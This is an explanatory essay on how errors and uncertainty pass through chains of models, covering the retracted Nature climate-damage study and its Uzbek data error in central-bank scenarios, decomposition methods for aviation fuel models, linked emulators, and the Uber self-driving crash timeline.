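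Where the law does require an estimate, agencies must follow Circular A-4, a 2003 budget-office guideline. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, a law firm's summary, this means using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. At those rates, $100 of damage in 100 years is worth about $5 and about 12 cents today. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes an Environmental Protection Agency program that still had a default rate of 2% nearly ten months after the order that reinstated the 2003 guideline. The agency told staff to type in the new rates by hand, so anyone who forgot would have got a result at the old rate.

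When the EPA proposed in June 2025 to repeal limits on carbon pollution from power plants, its analysis put no dollar value on the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). Leaving climate damage out of a cost-benefit analysis gives the same total as valuing it at zero, which is lower than the value DICE gives at any of the discount rates Stern and Nordhaus argued over.

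## One country's data in the climate scenarios used by central banks

DICE converts warming into lost output using a formula with two constants that researchers have to estimate. One way is to look at how regional economies grew after unusually warm or wet years. In November 2024, a network of central banks adopted a damage function that three researchers had estimated this way, and the losses in its climate scenarios rose by a factor of two to four. Nine months later, three economists reported that wrong output figures for Uzbekistan alone had roughly tripled the losses in the underlying study.

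The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) has 147 central banks and supervisors as members. It publishes scenarios, which are consistent sets of paths for emissions, temperature and GDP under different climate policies. A bank can feed a GDP path into its own model of loan defaults to see how its loans would perform. By that point, the Uzbek figures have passed from a database to a regression, then to a damage function, a macroeconomic model and finally the bank.

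### From regional records to a 19% loss

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, an article in the journal Nature, set out to estimate how long a change in the weather goes on depressing growth. All three worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). Their output data came from DOSE, a database of output per person in 1,660 regions of 83 countries, such as American states and Chinese provinces. They matched it with daily weather records and calculated five measures for each region and year: average temperature, day-to-day temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. For one such measure C, and leaving out a term that lets the effect depend on a region's usual climate, the model is

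g(r, y) = μ(r) + η(y) + k(r)·y + Σ α(L)·ΔC(r, y − L) + ε(r, y)

Here g is the growth of region r in year y, measured as the change in the logarithm of output per person. The constant μ accounts for lasting differences between regions, η accounts for worldwide shocks such as a recession, and k gives each region its own trend. ΔC(r, y − L) is the change in the climate measure L years earlier, α(L) is the effect of that change on growth in year y, and ε is the remainder.

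The size of the projected loss depends on how many of the α(L) differ from zero. If only α(0) does, a degree of warming lowers output once and growth then returns to normal, which economists call a level effect. If growth never recovers, losses keep accumulating indefinitely, which they call a growth effect. Kotz and colleagues looked for something in between and detected effects up to 8–10 years after a temperature change and up to about four years after a rainfall change.

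They then took future climate changes from 21 climate models, multiplied them by the estimated coefficients and added the result to a baseline growth forecast for each region. Average income in 2049 was 19% lower than in a world without further climate change, with a likely range (the middle two-thirds of their simulations) of 11–29%. The loss came to 38 trillion dollars a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. Incomes would still be higher than today's in most places. When they used average temperature as the only climate measure, the loss was 13%.

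This projection relies on a weak signal. Kotz and colleagues estimate that their climate terms explain under 5% of the historical variance in growth, and they acknowledge that the method has to extrapolate because future warming will far exceed the historical fluctuations. When a signal is this weak, a few extreme records can have an effect of similar size.

### From the regression to the scenarios

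Phase IV of the NGFS scenarios used a 2020 damage function, also co-written by Wenz, that was based only on average temperature. For Phase V, NGFS (2024) replaced it with the function from the Nature paper. Projected global GDP losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. NGFS attributes most of the increase to the lagged effects. The figures probably understate how much the function itself changed, because NGFS also switched to median assumptions in Phase V. In earlier versions, it had paired deliberately adverse assumptions with a function it thought likely to underestimate losses.

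When NGFS presented Phase V, it told users that the scenarios "now more accurately reflect current reality". It also warned them that the estimates have a wide confidence interval and that the function leaves out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. Neither warning would have led a user to suspect the underlying records. PIK, the authors' institute, is also one of the institutes that build the scenarios.

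Two models use the damage function. REMIND-MAgPIE, an integrated assessment model, calculates energy and emissions paths, and NiGEM, a model of the world economy, calculates GDP, inflation and similar quantities. NGFS (2025) later listed the affected outputs, which include every "physical" and "combined" result from NiGEM, all results of the REMIND-MAgPIE runs with integrated damages, and any GDP figure labeled "Kotz-Wenz". The transition results, which cover the cost of climate policy, did not depend on the paper.

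*New NGFS scenarios*, from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, reported the higher losses and noted that they lay in the upper part of the range in the literature. *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, by European Central Bank economists in World Commerce Review, explained the new function. Evidence that supervisors used Phase V in their stress tests is harder to find. The exercises listed in *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, a review by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, all used earlier versions. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used Phase II, the Monetary Authority of Singapore used Phase III, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank of Japan used Phase IV.

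*The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) also repeated the paper's 11–29% range as the loss the world economy is heading towards. According to AFP's *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge*, the paper informed policy at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US federal government.

### Dropping one country at a time

Suspicion first fell on the model's projection that, with high emissions, global GDP in 2100 would be 62% lower than without climate change. "Most people think that 20 percent is a very big number," Solomon Hsiang, an economist at Stanford University, told AFP. Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, looked for the source of the number. According to a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, they removed one country at a time from the dataset and recalculated the result. The projection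 collapsed without Uzbekistan, but removing any other country made little difference.

*Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, Nature, August 2025) shows that removing Uzbekistan from the data lowers the projected economic loss from 62% to 23% for 2100 and from 19% to 6% for 2050. EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports the same result. The lower figures agree closely with earlier studies.

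The Uzbek records were obviously implausible. They showed the country's output falling by almost 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. According to World Bank figures cited in Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts*, the country's growth ranged from −0.2% to 7.7% a year.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fall in 2000 to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995–1999 came from United Nations reports, which express output in purchasing-power dollars, a unit that adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. Whoever compiled the series converted them into local currency at the market exchange rate, which made them far too high. From 2000 the figures came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency. The apparent collapse came from this change of source, but the regression included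 it as a real economic event that the weather might explain.

The journal's reviewers missed the jump. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz also missed it two months after publication, when they issued *Author Correction* (2024) to fix misprinted values in several tables.

### How influence analysis works

The economists used a procedure that statisticians call influence analysis. The analyst drops one unit of the data, refits the whole model and compares the new final output with the original, then restores the unit and repeats the process for the next one. Here each unit was a country, so the test took 83 refits of a regression. Dropping Uzbekistan cut the estimated mid-century loss from 19% to 6%. That change of 13 percentage points is larger than the distance from the central estimate to either end of the published range.

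Suppose an estimate uses 100 growth records, half from years when a region warmed by half a degree and half from years when it cooled by half a degree. Average growth, on the logarithmic scale, is 0.025 in the warming years and 0.035 in the cooling years. The estimated effect of one degree of warming is the difference, −0.01, or a loss of about 1% of output. Now suppose one of the warming-year records wrongly shows a 90% fall, which is −2.30 on the logarithmic scale. The warming-year average drops to about −0.022, and the estimated effect becomes −0.057, more than five times as large. The direction of the error depends on the weather in the year of the mistake. The same mistake in a cooling year would have made the estimate +0.037, and warming would have appeared to help the economy.

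The real dataset has roughly 35,000 records, so each has much less influence. But least-squares regression minimises the sum of squared errors, and a record 2.30 away from its expected value adds as much to that sum as 529 records that are each 0.1 away. Uzbekistan also supplied one such record for each of its regions in the same year.

Dropping one region at a time would have shown much less than dropping the whole country, because the other Uzbek regions had the same error and would have kept the estimate about the same. Records that share a source, a currency conversion or a compiler can all be wrong together, so an analyst should drop them together. For this dataset, that means leaving out each country, each year and each data source in turn.

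A country's data can have a large influence on a result without being wrong. The country might have an unusual history that carries real information, and discarding its data would then bias the result. Influence analysis identifies the records that someone should check by hand, and Hsiang's team checked Uzbekistan's before drawing its conclusion.

Climate economists already had related tools. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* (2018), Pretis, Schwarz and colleagues looked for outliers in national growth data by testing whether individual country-years needed their own correction. They kept 81 corrections, compared with about seven expected by chance, and suggested that measurement errors or the collapse of the Soviet Union might explain the outliers.

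### Why the confidence interval gave no warning

Kotz and colleagues varied their parameters across 1,000 simulations, drawing a climate model, a number of lags and a set of coefficients at random for each. The coefficients came from a bootstrap. They built artificial datasets, each made of 1,660 regions drawn with replacement from the real data, and refitted their regression to each one.

Uzbekistan has 14 regions at this level. If all 14 are in the database, the chance that a bootstrap dataset contains none of them is (1 − 14/1660)^1660, or less than one in a million. Practically all of the 1,000 refits therefore included the faulty records, and most included them many times. The resulting interval of 11–29% shows how much the estimate would vary among datasets with the same mistake. Without Uzbekistan, the model gives 6%, which is outside this interval.

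Anyone further down the chain who drew new values from the published confidence intervals would have had the same problem, because a central estimate and its interval come from the same records. Even a full global sensitivity analysis would have attributed the variance only to the climate models, the lags and the coefficients, because the dataset was held fixed.

Resampling whole countries would have worked better. With 83 countries, each bootstrap dataset would have had a (82/83)^83, or about 37%, chance of leaving out Uzbekistan and its faulty records, so the range would probably have extended to much smaller losses. That would have alerted the authors to a problem without identifying the country responsible.

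### Regions that move together

The other critique in Nature, Schötz (2025), *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, also questioned the uncertainty estimates, but by examining the model's residuals rather than looking for bad data. Residuals are the part of each region's growth that the model leaves unexplained. Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and also at PIK, found that their average correlation was 0.65 between regions of the same country and close to zero between different years in the same region.

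Kotz and colleagues allowed for correlation over time within a region but treated different regions as independent. Dividing each country into about 20 regions gave them far more observations than a national dataset, but the gain in information was much smaller. If 20 regions have a correlation of 0.65 and share the same weather, they carry about as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5 independent ones. Weather varies within a country, so the real loss of information is smaller, but the published intervals were still too narrow.

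Schötz recalculated the results with methods that allow for correlation within countries. None of the coefficients on average temperature, the most important variable in the paper, remained statistically significant. In the paper, losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049, but in the corrected version this happened only after 2100. The criteria used to justify the number of lags also assume independent residuals, and after a simplified correction, a model with no climate variables at all scored best on them. The corrected intervals are wide enough to include both no harm to growth and large losses, so this analysis of these data cannot establish which is right.

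### Adding up the lags

Greg Hopper objects to how the model turns coefficients into losses. He writes for the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, which have an interest in milder stress tests. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, he argues that the model adds up lagged effects over many years without letting them fade, which probably exaggerates the damage, and that a model with fewer lags would be more appropriate.

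Suppose a degree of warming lowers growth by one percentage point in the year it happens. If the effect ends there, output is about 1% lower. If the same effect recurs in each of the next ten years, output ends up about 10% lower. If the effect halves every year, output ends up about 2% lower. Researchers have to use the data to tell these cases apart, but a record of about 21 years per region provides limited evidence about effects that lag by ten years.

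Kotz and colleagues argued that their approach was conservative, because it starts from a one-off effect and adds persistence only where the data support it. They also reported that a version limiting how much the lags could oscillate gave similar totals. But Schötz's analysis weakens this defence, because with corrected errors the data support few lags. NGFS attributed most of the rise in Phase V losses to persistence, so the number of lags is probably a dominant assumption, separate from the Uzbek data.

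According to the Western Standard, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist critical of the study, dates the first version of Hopper's critique to 9 December 2024. That was about a month after the release of Phase V and eight months before Nature published the other two critiques.

### The same data, two lessons

The researchers largely accepted the criticisms and published a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek figures for 1995–1999, removed growth rates that compared two different data sources, added a quadratic term to each region's trend, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The median loss fell from 18.8% to 17.4%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK maintains in *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) that the core findings hold. Annual damage in dollars fell proportionally more than the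 percentage loss, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, because the revision shifted losses towards poorer regions. The ratio of damage to the cost of cutting emissions fell from six to five.

Bearpark and colleagues got 6% from the same model without Uzbekistan. The two sides' results seem to contradict each other because the critics changed only the data, while the authors changed both the data and the model.

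| Uzbekistan's records | Mid-century loss, original model | Mid-century loss, revised model |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 19% | – |
| Left out | 6% | within the 6–31% range |
| Corrected | – | 17% |

PIK's account gives no figure for the original model run on corrected data (the bottom cell of the middle column). If Uzbekistan's true growth was as steady as the World Bank figures suggest, the estimate should be close to 6%. In that case, the other changes to the model, mainly the trend term and the removal of some growth rates, must have raised it back to 17%, moving it about as far as the Uzbek error did.

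The critics and the authors interpret this differently. Hsiang, quoted by illuminem, objects to altering an experiment's design until it gives the desired answer. On this view, the new controls are suspect because the authors chose them after seeing the results without them. PIK replies that every revision responded to a point the critics had raised, and that the result no longer depends on Uzbekistan. A trend term is also reasonable to include, since it keeps slow economic change from being counted as a climate effect. Both positions are defensible, but a test could narrow the disagreement. Three of the changes can affect the median, so running the model with every combination would take eight runs and show which one matters.

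Independent projections by researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, give the authors some support. They used different data and found losses of the same sign and order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, though, since 6% and 17% also have the same order of magnitude.

Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn papers, that the revision does not resolve the correlation problem, because regions in the same economic zone move together however far apart they are. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance. Both statements can be true. In Schötz's analysis, regions more than 1,000 km apart have an average correlation of 0.66 if they are in the same country and −0.02 if they are not. Most distant pairs are in different countries, so the average over all pairs falls towards zero with distance, even though distant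 regions within large countries such as China and the United States remain strongly correlated. A limit of 500 km therefore probably still understates the uncertainty, and the 6–31% range may be too narrow.

### Two notices and a retraction

On 22 August 2025, NGFS posted a notice on the Phase V web page telling users that the paper had received critiques and that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was a fair description of the median, but the bottom of the likely range had dropped from 11% to 6%. NGFS did not mention Uzbekistan or the critics' much lower figure. The notice reached only people who returned to the page, and a bank that had downloaded the data the previous winter would have found no sign of a problem in its files.

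Nature retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, by which time other researchers had cited it 168 times. In the retraction notice, the authors acknowledged that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". They agreed to the retraction and will submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

The same day, NGFS (2025) issued a second, much fuller statement that named Uzbekistan and the correlation between regions. NGFS asked users to take the retraction into account and identified the outputs that were unaffected, including the estimates for acute events such as floods and storms, which it had carried over from Phase IV. It did not withdraw Phase V or publish replacement figures, but it promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios and a new independent scientific advisory committee.

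The resubmitted paper is still under review. In 2026, EDHEC's researchers expected the revision to take time and the debate to continue. NGFS scheduled the next version, Phase VI, for the end of 2026 and had not released it by early December. Meanwhile, NGFS (2026) published work on droughts, heatwaves, floods and cyclones that takes its shocks from the Phase IV calibration, which does not depend on the retracted paper. Economists have not agreed on a replacement. In *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*, an August 2026 briefing for German journalists, Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne (2026) discussed damage estimates that still differed widely.

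### The damage function against the climate path

Two Bank of England staff members, Somaiya and Holden (2026), have since compared uncertainty in the damage function with uncertainty about the climate itself. In *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, a November post on the staff blog, they first ran temperature paths from the whole range of climate scenarios through a single damage function, in which warming lowers the level of output without changing its growth rate. Losses ranged from 0% to 7% of GDP, and all of that spread comes from uncertainty about emissions and how the climate responds to them.

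Somaiya and Holden represented economic uncertainty with three functions from a 2025 meta-analysis of published estimates by Howard and Sterner. In the first, warming lowers the level of output; in the second, it lowers long-run growth; and the third adds the effects of catastrophes. Somaiya and Holden found that estimating the economic damage from climate change adds more uncertainty than projecting the climate itself. They note that the current set of climate scenarios includes a very high emissions path that is implausible according to newer work. Leaving it out would narrow the climate range and strengthen their conclusion.

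The first two functions differ on persistence, the question that divided Hopper from Kotz and colleagues. A supervisor who runs several temperature paths through one damage function therefore explores the smaller uncertainty and holds the larger one fixed. With Somaiya and Holden's method, that supervisor could see how much published functions differ. But the method uses each function as originally estimated, so a mistake like the Uzbek error would look like an ordinary disagreement between economists.

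## Aviation models owned by different teams

Hsiang's team found the Uzbek error because it had the whole dataset and could rerun the regression. In many chains, nobody has that kind of access. One group maintains the first model, another maintains the second on different computers, and neither can run the other's software. In *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems*, Amaral, Allaire and Willcox (2014) developed a method for "feed-forward" chains, which have no loops. It lets each group test its own stage alone and still work out the uncertainty of the whole chain. The three engineers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later tried the method on two aviation models.

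### From an aircraft design to a fuel figure

The first aviation model is TASOpt, which Mark Drela wrote at MIT. It calculates how large an aircraft's wings, structure and engines must be from the properties of its materials, engines and planned flight. The second is the Aviation Environmental Design Tool (AEDT), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to estimate fuel burn, emissions and noise. Governments need such estimates because the UN's aviation body has set a goal of improving fuel efficiency by 2% a year until 2050.

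Amaral, Allaire and colleagues, in *A Decomposition-Based Uncertainty Quantification Approach for Environmental Impacts of Aviation Technology*, studied the Boeing 737-800. They gave each of 27 TASOpt inputs a range and treated every value in it as equally likely. The starting cruise altitude, for example, lies between 34,000 and 36,000 feet. The output is the fuel energy needed to carry a kilogram of payload one kilometre, calculated over 20 US routes.

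The handoff between the two models is unusually wide. AEDT describes an aircraft with about 100 coefficients, which TASOpt does not produce directly. Each sampled aircraft therefore flies 100 simulated missions in TASOpt, and a regression fits the coefficients to the results. For thrust F in a climb at altitude h, it finds the three constants in

F = C₁(1 − h/C₂ + C₃h²)

One run of the whole chain takes about three minutes on a desktop computer, so 10,000 runs take about three weeks.

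This translation introduces its own errors. When the researchers simulated the same aircraft in both models, AEDT's fuel burn was 5.4% higher on a flight of 850 nautical miles, 9.6% higher on one of 1,520 and 3.1% higher on one of 2,300. They traced the largest gap to AEDT's rule of setting takeoff weight by distance band. A flight of 1,520 nautical miles falls just inside the band from 1,500 to 2,499, so AEDT gives it the takeoff weight of a much longer flight.

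### Sampling first and reweighting later

First, before anyone knows what the upstream stage will send, the downstream team guesses a probability distribution, with density p, for its inputs and draws many inputs from it. The team runs its stage on each input and stores the inputs with their outputs. Every team in the chain can do this at the same time.

The upstream results then give the true density of the inputs, q. The downstream team weights each stored input x in proportion to q(x)/p(x), scaling the weights to add up to 1, and doesn't need to run its stage again. The weights correct for inputs that the guess made too common or too rare. Each stored output takes the weight of its input, so the weighted outputs approximate what the stage would have produced from the true inputs. The team passes this distribution to the next team, which reweights its own stored runs, and so on to the end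 of the chain.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Amaral and colleagues proved that the result approaches that of a full simulation as the number of samples grows, if the stages are reasonably smooth and each guess covers every input the upstream stage might send. They first tried it on four models of a gas turbine, which calculate blade temperature, blade lifetime, engine power and revenue. After changing the ranges of several inputs, they got an accurate new distribution of revenue without rerunning any model. When they changed a cooling factor in the temperature model, they had to rerun only that model.

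Some stored runs end up with almost no weight, so the method is less accurate than a full simulation with the same number of samples.

### A warning that a stage is outside its tested range

Suppose a team tested its stage on 1,000 inputs drawn from N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the upstream stage sends N(1,1). The ratio of the two densities is

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(x − 0.5)

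A stored run at x = −1 gets a weight of 0.22 before scaling, and one at x = 2 gets 4.48, about 20 times as much. The answer now depends heavily on relatively few runs. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted runs would be about as informative:

n_eff = 1 / Σwᵢ²

where the wᵢ are the scaled weights. If all n weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one run has all the weight, n_eff is 1. When upstream sends N(μ,1), the effective share of a large sample is exp(−μ²).

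| Upstream sends | Effective share of the sample | Effective runs out of 1,000 | Stored runs above the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 100% | 1,000 | 500 |
| N(0.5,1) | 78% | 779 | 309 |
| N(1,1) | 37% | 368 | 159 |
| N(2,1) | 2% | 18 | 23 |

In the last row, half of the real inputs now lie above 2, where the team has only about 23 test runs, so the number also serves as a warning. The team's stage may still work well there, but there is very little evidence either way. Most teams that receive a number from upstream have no comparable check, and their stage will return an answer for almost any input.

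A guess that is too wide also wastes samples, though less dangerously. Amaral and colleagues tested a stage with two inputs and 256 samples. When the variance of the guess was 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times the true variance, the effective sample size was 220, 140, 75 and 40, and the estimates got worse as it fell. They leave the minimum acceptable size to the user. A team whose effective sample size falls below that minimum should rerun its stage on the true inputs. This gives up some of the separation between teams, but only one stage has to be rerun.

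The warning can fail if the stored runs miss part of the true distribution. Suppose the upstream stage sends values drawn from N(0,1) nine times out of ten, and values near 8 the rest of the time. None of the 1,000 stored runs is near 8, so their weights are all about equal and the effective sample size is close to 1,000. Yet a tenth of the real inputs fall in a range the team has never tested. The team can detect the gap from the unscaled ratios q/p, which average about 0.9 instead of 1. A simpler check is to count how many upstream values lie beyond the most extreme input the team has tested.

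### Fifteen variables out of a hundred

Effective sample size falls quickly as the number of handoff variables grows. For AEDT, the researchers guessed a multivariate bell curve with the mean and covariance of a sample of TASOpt's outputs, then tripled the covariance to be safe. If the true distribution were a bell curve with the original covariance, tripling it would reduce the effective sample size to 75% of the actual sample with one variable, 1.2% with 15, and practically zero with 100.

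They therefore ran a sensitivity analysis of AEDT alone, found that 15 of the 100 coefficients accounted for almost all the variation in its output, and used only those 15 in the reweighting. Density estimates are also unreliable with this many variables, so the researchers instead used optimisation to find the weights that bring the distribution of the stored inputs as close as possible to the one from upstream. Amaral's 2015 doctoral thesis, *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty quantification of multicomponent systems*, shows that this is a standard type of problem that existing algorithms solve efficiently even for large samples.

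The choice of these 15 variables was not clear-cut. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Aviation Fuel Burn Performance*, a report for the FAA, Amaral, de la Rosa Blanco and colleagues (2016) had used a different screening method together with engineering judgement and kept 17 coefficients, only about six of which were among the 15. Both sets still gave good results, probably because the coefficients all describe the same aircraft and are so strongly related that different subsets contain much the same information.

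### Comparison with the full simulation

To check their method, the researchers ran the two models together from end to end, which the method is meant to avoid. The reweighted stages closely matched the full simulation on both the distribution of fuel use and the first-order indices of the 27 inputs. Amaral and colleagues attribute the small remaining difference to the 85 coefficients they left out and the limited number of samples. They plot the two sets of results side by side as curves and bars but don't measure the distance between them. The test was also easier than the method's intended use, because the guess for AEDT came from actual upstream results, which in the 2016 version were 1,000 runs of the full chain. A team with no access to the upstream model would have to guess more widely and would lose more of its sample.

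A few of the 27 inputs dominated the output. The 2016 report lists them for the 737-800 and for two versions of the D8, an MIT-designed aircraft with a wide "double bubble" body. The averages and standard deviations are in kilojoules per kilogram of payload per kilometre.

| Aircraft | Average fuel energy | Standard deviation | Inputs that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-800 | 3.12 | 0.064 | Cruise altitude, allowable stress in the wing caps |
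| D8, current technology | 1.81 | 0.033 | Six inputs, including cruise speed and turbine temperatures |
| D8, advanced technology | 1.10 | 0.015 | Cruise speed, turbine inlet temperature |

Wing caps are the parts of the wing structure that resist bending. For the 737-800, both leading inputs strongly affect the aircraft's empty weight, and therefore how much payload it can carry. The advanced D8 has different leading inputs, so a research budget based on the 737's ranking would be wasted on it.

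As with DICE, the ranking depends on the range assigned to each input. The allowable stress varied by 5% either way, but the efficiency of the low-pressure compressor varied only between 0.936 and 0.938, so it was unlikely to rank among the dominant inputs.

The standard deviation for the 737-800 is about 2% of the average, while the two models' estimates of the fuel burned on a single flight differed by 3% to 10%. The handoff between the models may therefore be a bigger source of error than all 27 inputs. An error in the same direction on every flight would shift the average and leave the ranking of inputs roughly the same. The full simulation and the reweighted one used the same translation between the models, so their close match is evidence that the reweighting works, but not that the translation is accurate.

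### Shared causes lost at a handoff

A marginal distribution describes one variable but not its relationship to others. If a downstream team receives a marginal distribution for each input, it will probably treat the inputs as independent, even if they share an upstream cause.

The 2014 paper illustrates this with three stages that only add. Let a, b and c be independent inputs from N(0,1). One stage calculates u = a + b, another calculates v = b + c, and the last calculates

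y = u + v = a + 2b + c

The variance of y is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. If the last team receives only the marginal distributions of u and v, each with a variance of 2, and treats u and v as independent, it calculates a variance of 4 for y. It then estimates a 0.6% chance that y exceeds 5, when the true chance is 2.1%.

As in the clothing shop, the team also misses the dominant assumption. In the full chain, b explains two-thirds of the variance of y, but in the last team's analysis, u and v explain half each and b does not appear. The team can also overestimate the variance. If the last stage calculated u − v, b would cancel out and the true variance would be 2, but the team would still get 4.

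To avoid this, the teams have to send more than the marginals. If the first two stages each report the joint distribution of their output and b, the last team can reconstruct how u and v vary together:

q(u, v) = ∫ q(b, u) · q(b, v) / q(b) db

It then reweights its stored runs with q(u, v). The formula requires u and v to be independent once b is known. It also requires both upstream teams to record b and know they are using the same quantity, which is harder to arrange when they belong to different organisations.

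The gas turbine has two such shared causes, gas temperature and coolant flow. Hotter gas increases the engine's power but shortens the life of its blades, while more coolant reduces power and extends blade life. The revenue model multiplies power by lifetime. If its owners treated power and lifetime as independent, they would count too many engines with both high power and long-lived blades, and too many with neither, so they would probably overstate the uncertainty in revenue.

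### Linked emulators

Each team can instead share a fast statistical approximation of its model, called an emulator. The team runs the real model at a limited number of inputs and fits the emulator to the results. The emulator is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a variance for the output at any new input. The variance is small near the inputs the team has run and grows with distance from them.

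Kyzyurova, Berger and Wolpert (2018), in *Coupling computer models through linking their statistical emulators*, showed how to join emulators that separate teams have built. For an input x to the first stage, an intermediate result w and a final output y, the linked prediction is

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|w) · p(w|x) dw

This integral averages the second emulator's predictions over the first emulator's distribution for w. Suppose the first emulator predicts that w is 10 with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, y rises by 3 for each unit of w, and the prediction of y at any given w has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of y is then 3² × 1² + 2² = 13, where 9 comes from the first emulator and 4 from the second. The standard deviation is about 3.6, compared with 2 if the first team had sent only the number 10. The integral is harder for curved relationships, but Kyzyurova and colleagues derived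 exact formulas for the mean and variance of the combined prediction.

*Linked Gaussian Process Emulation for Systems of Computer Models using Matérn Kernels* (Ming and Guillas, 2019) compares linking separate emulators for each stage with fitting one emulator to the whole chain. The single emulator did worse in every example. The response of a whole chain can be much more irregular than that of any one stage, so a single emulator needs more runs to learn it. Every new run also has to go through all the stages, even if only one of them is hard to emulate. The paper's procedure instead gives more runs to the harder stages. The paper also extends the formulas for linked emulators to kernels that can fit less smooth functions, and to chains with any number of layers.

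Linking preserves a shared cause if the analyst feeds the same input x to every first-stage emulator. But the formulas assume that those emulators' errors are independent, which may not hold if they approximate related outputs of one model.

*On Uncertainty Quantification for Systems of Computer Models* (Kyzyurova, 2017), a doctoral thesis, includes an application to the ash cloud from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull in April 2010. It links an emulator of a model of the volcano's plume to an emulator of a model of how ash spreads through the air.

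### Machine-learning copies of a stage

Neural networks can also serve as emulators. *Probabilistic Surrogate Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification for Aviation Fleet Emissions* describes an emulator of a tool that forecasts a whole fleet's fuel use. The emulator is a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Its developers built it because most fleet studies report a single figure, which hides uncertainty about new technology, operations and fuels.

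Recent statistical work carries forward the uncertainty in a fast copy of a simulator. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) fits such a copy, draws many plausible sets of values for its parameters, and uses all of them in the next stage of the analysis, where a simpler method would use only the best fit. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise lists uncertainty propagation as a separate step after choosing the training runs and fitting the copy.

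Emulators also make a global sensitivity analysis practical. Estimating first-order and total indices for 27 inputs the usual way, with a sample size of 1,000, takes 29,000 model runs, or about two months at three minutes each. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports training emulators on roughly 100 runs of an Earth system model, holding back a fifth of them for testing, and calculating the indices from the emulators.

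An emulator's variance reflects only how much the emulator might differ from the model it copies. An emulator of AEDT would learn the takeoff-weight rule, so with enough training runs it would reproduce the excess fuel burn on a 1,520-mile flight, with a narrow uncertainty range.

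## A built-in rule in a self-driving car's software

AEDT's takeoff-weight rule distorted one fuel estimate by nearly 10%, but a built-in rule can do far more harm in a chain that acts on its own output within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until it was too late to stop.

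The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. The sensing stage turned their signals into objects with positions and speeds. The classification stage labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage then estimated where the object would go from its track (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal typical of its label. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. The planning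 stage changed the car's speed or steering if a predicted path crossed the car's own, and the braking stage carried out the plan within limits Uber had set.

Two assumptions in the prediction stage mattered in Tempe. One was that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, so the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian anywhere else. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

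The other assumption was that a new label meant a new object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier track. Until the software had built a new track, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. It never assigned a goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
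|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
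| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

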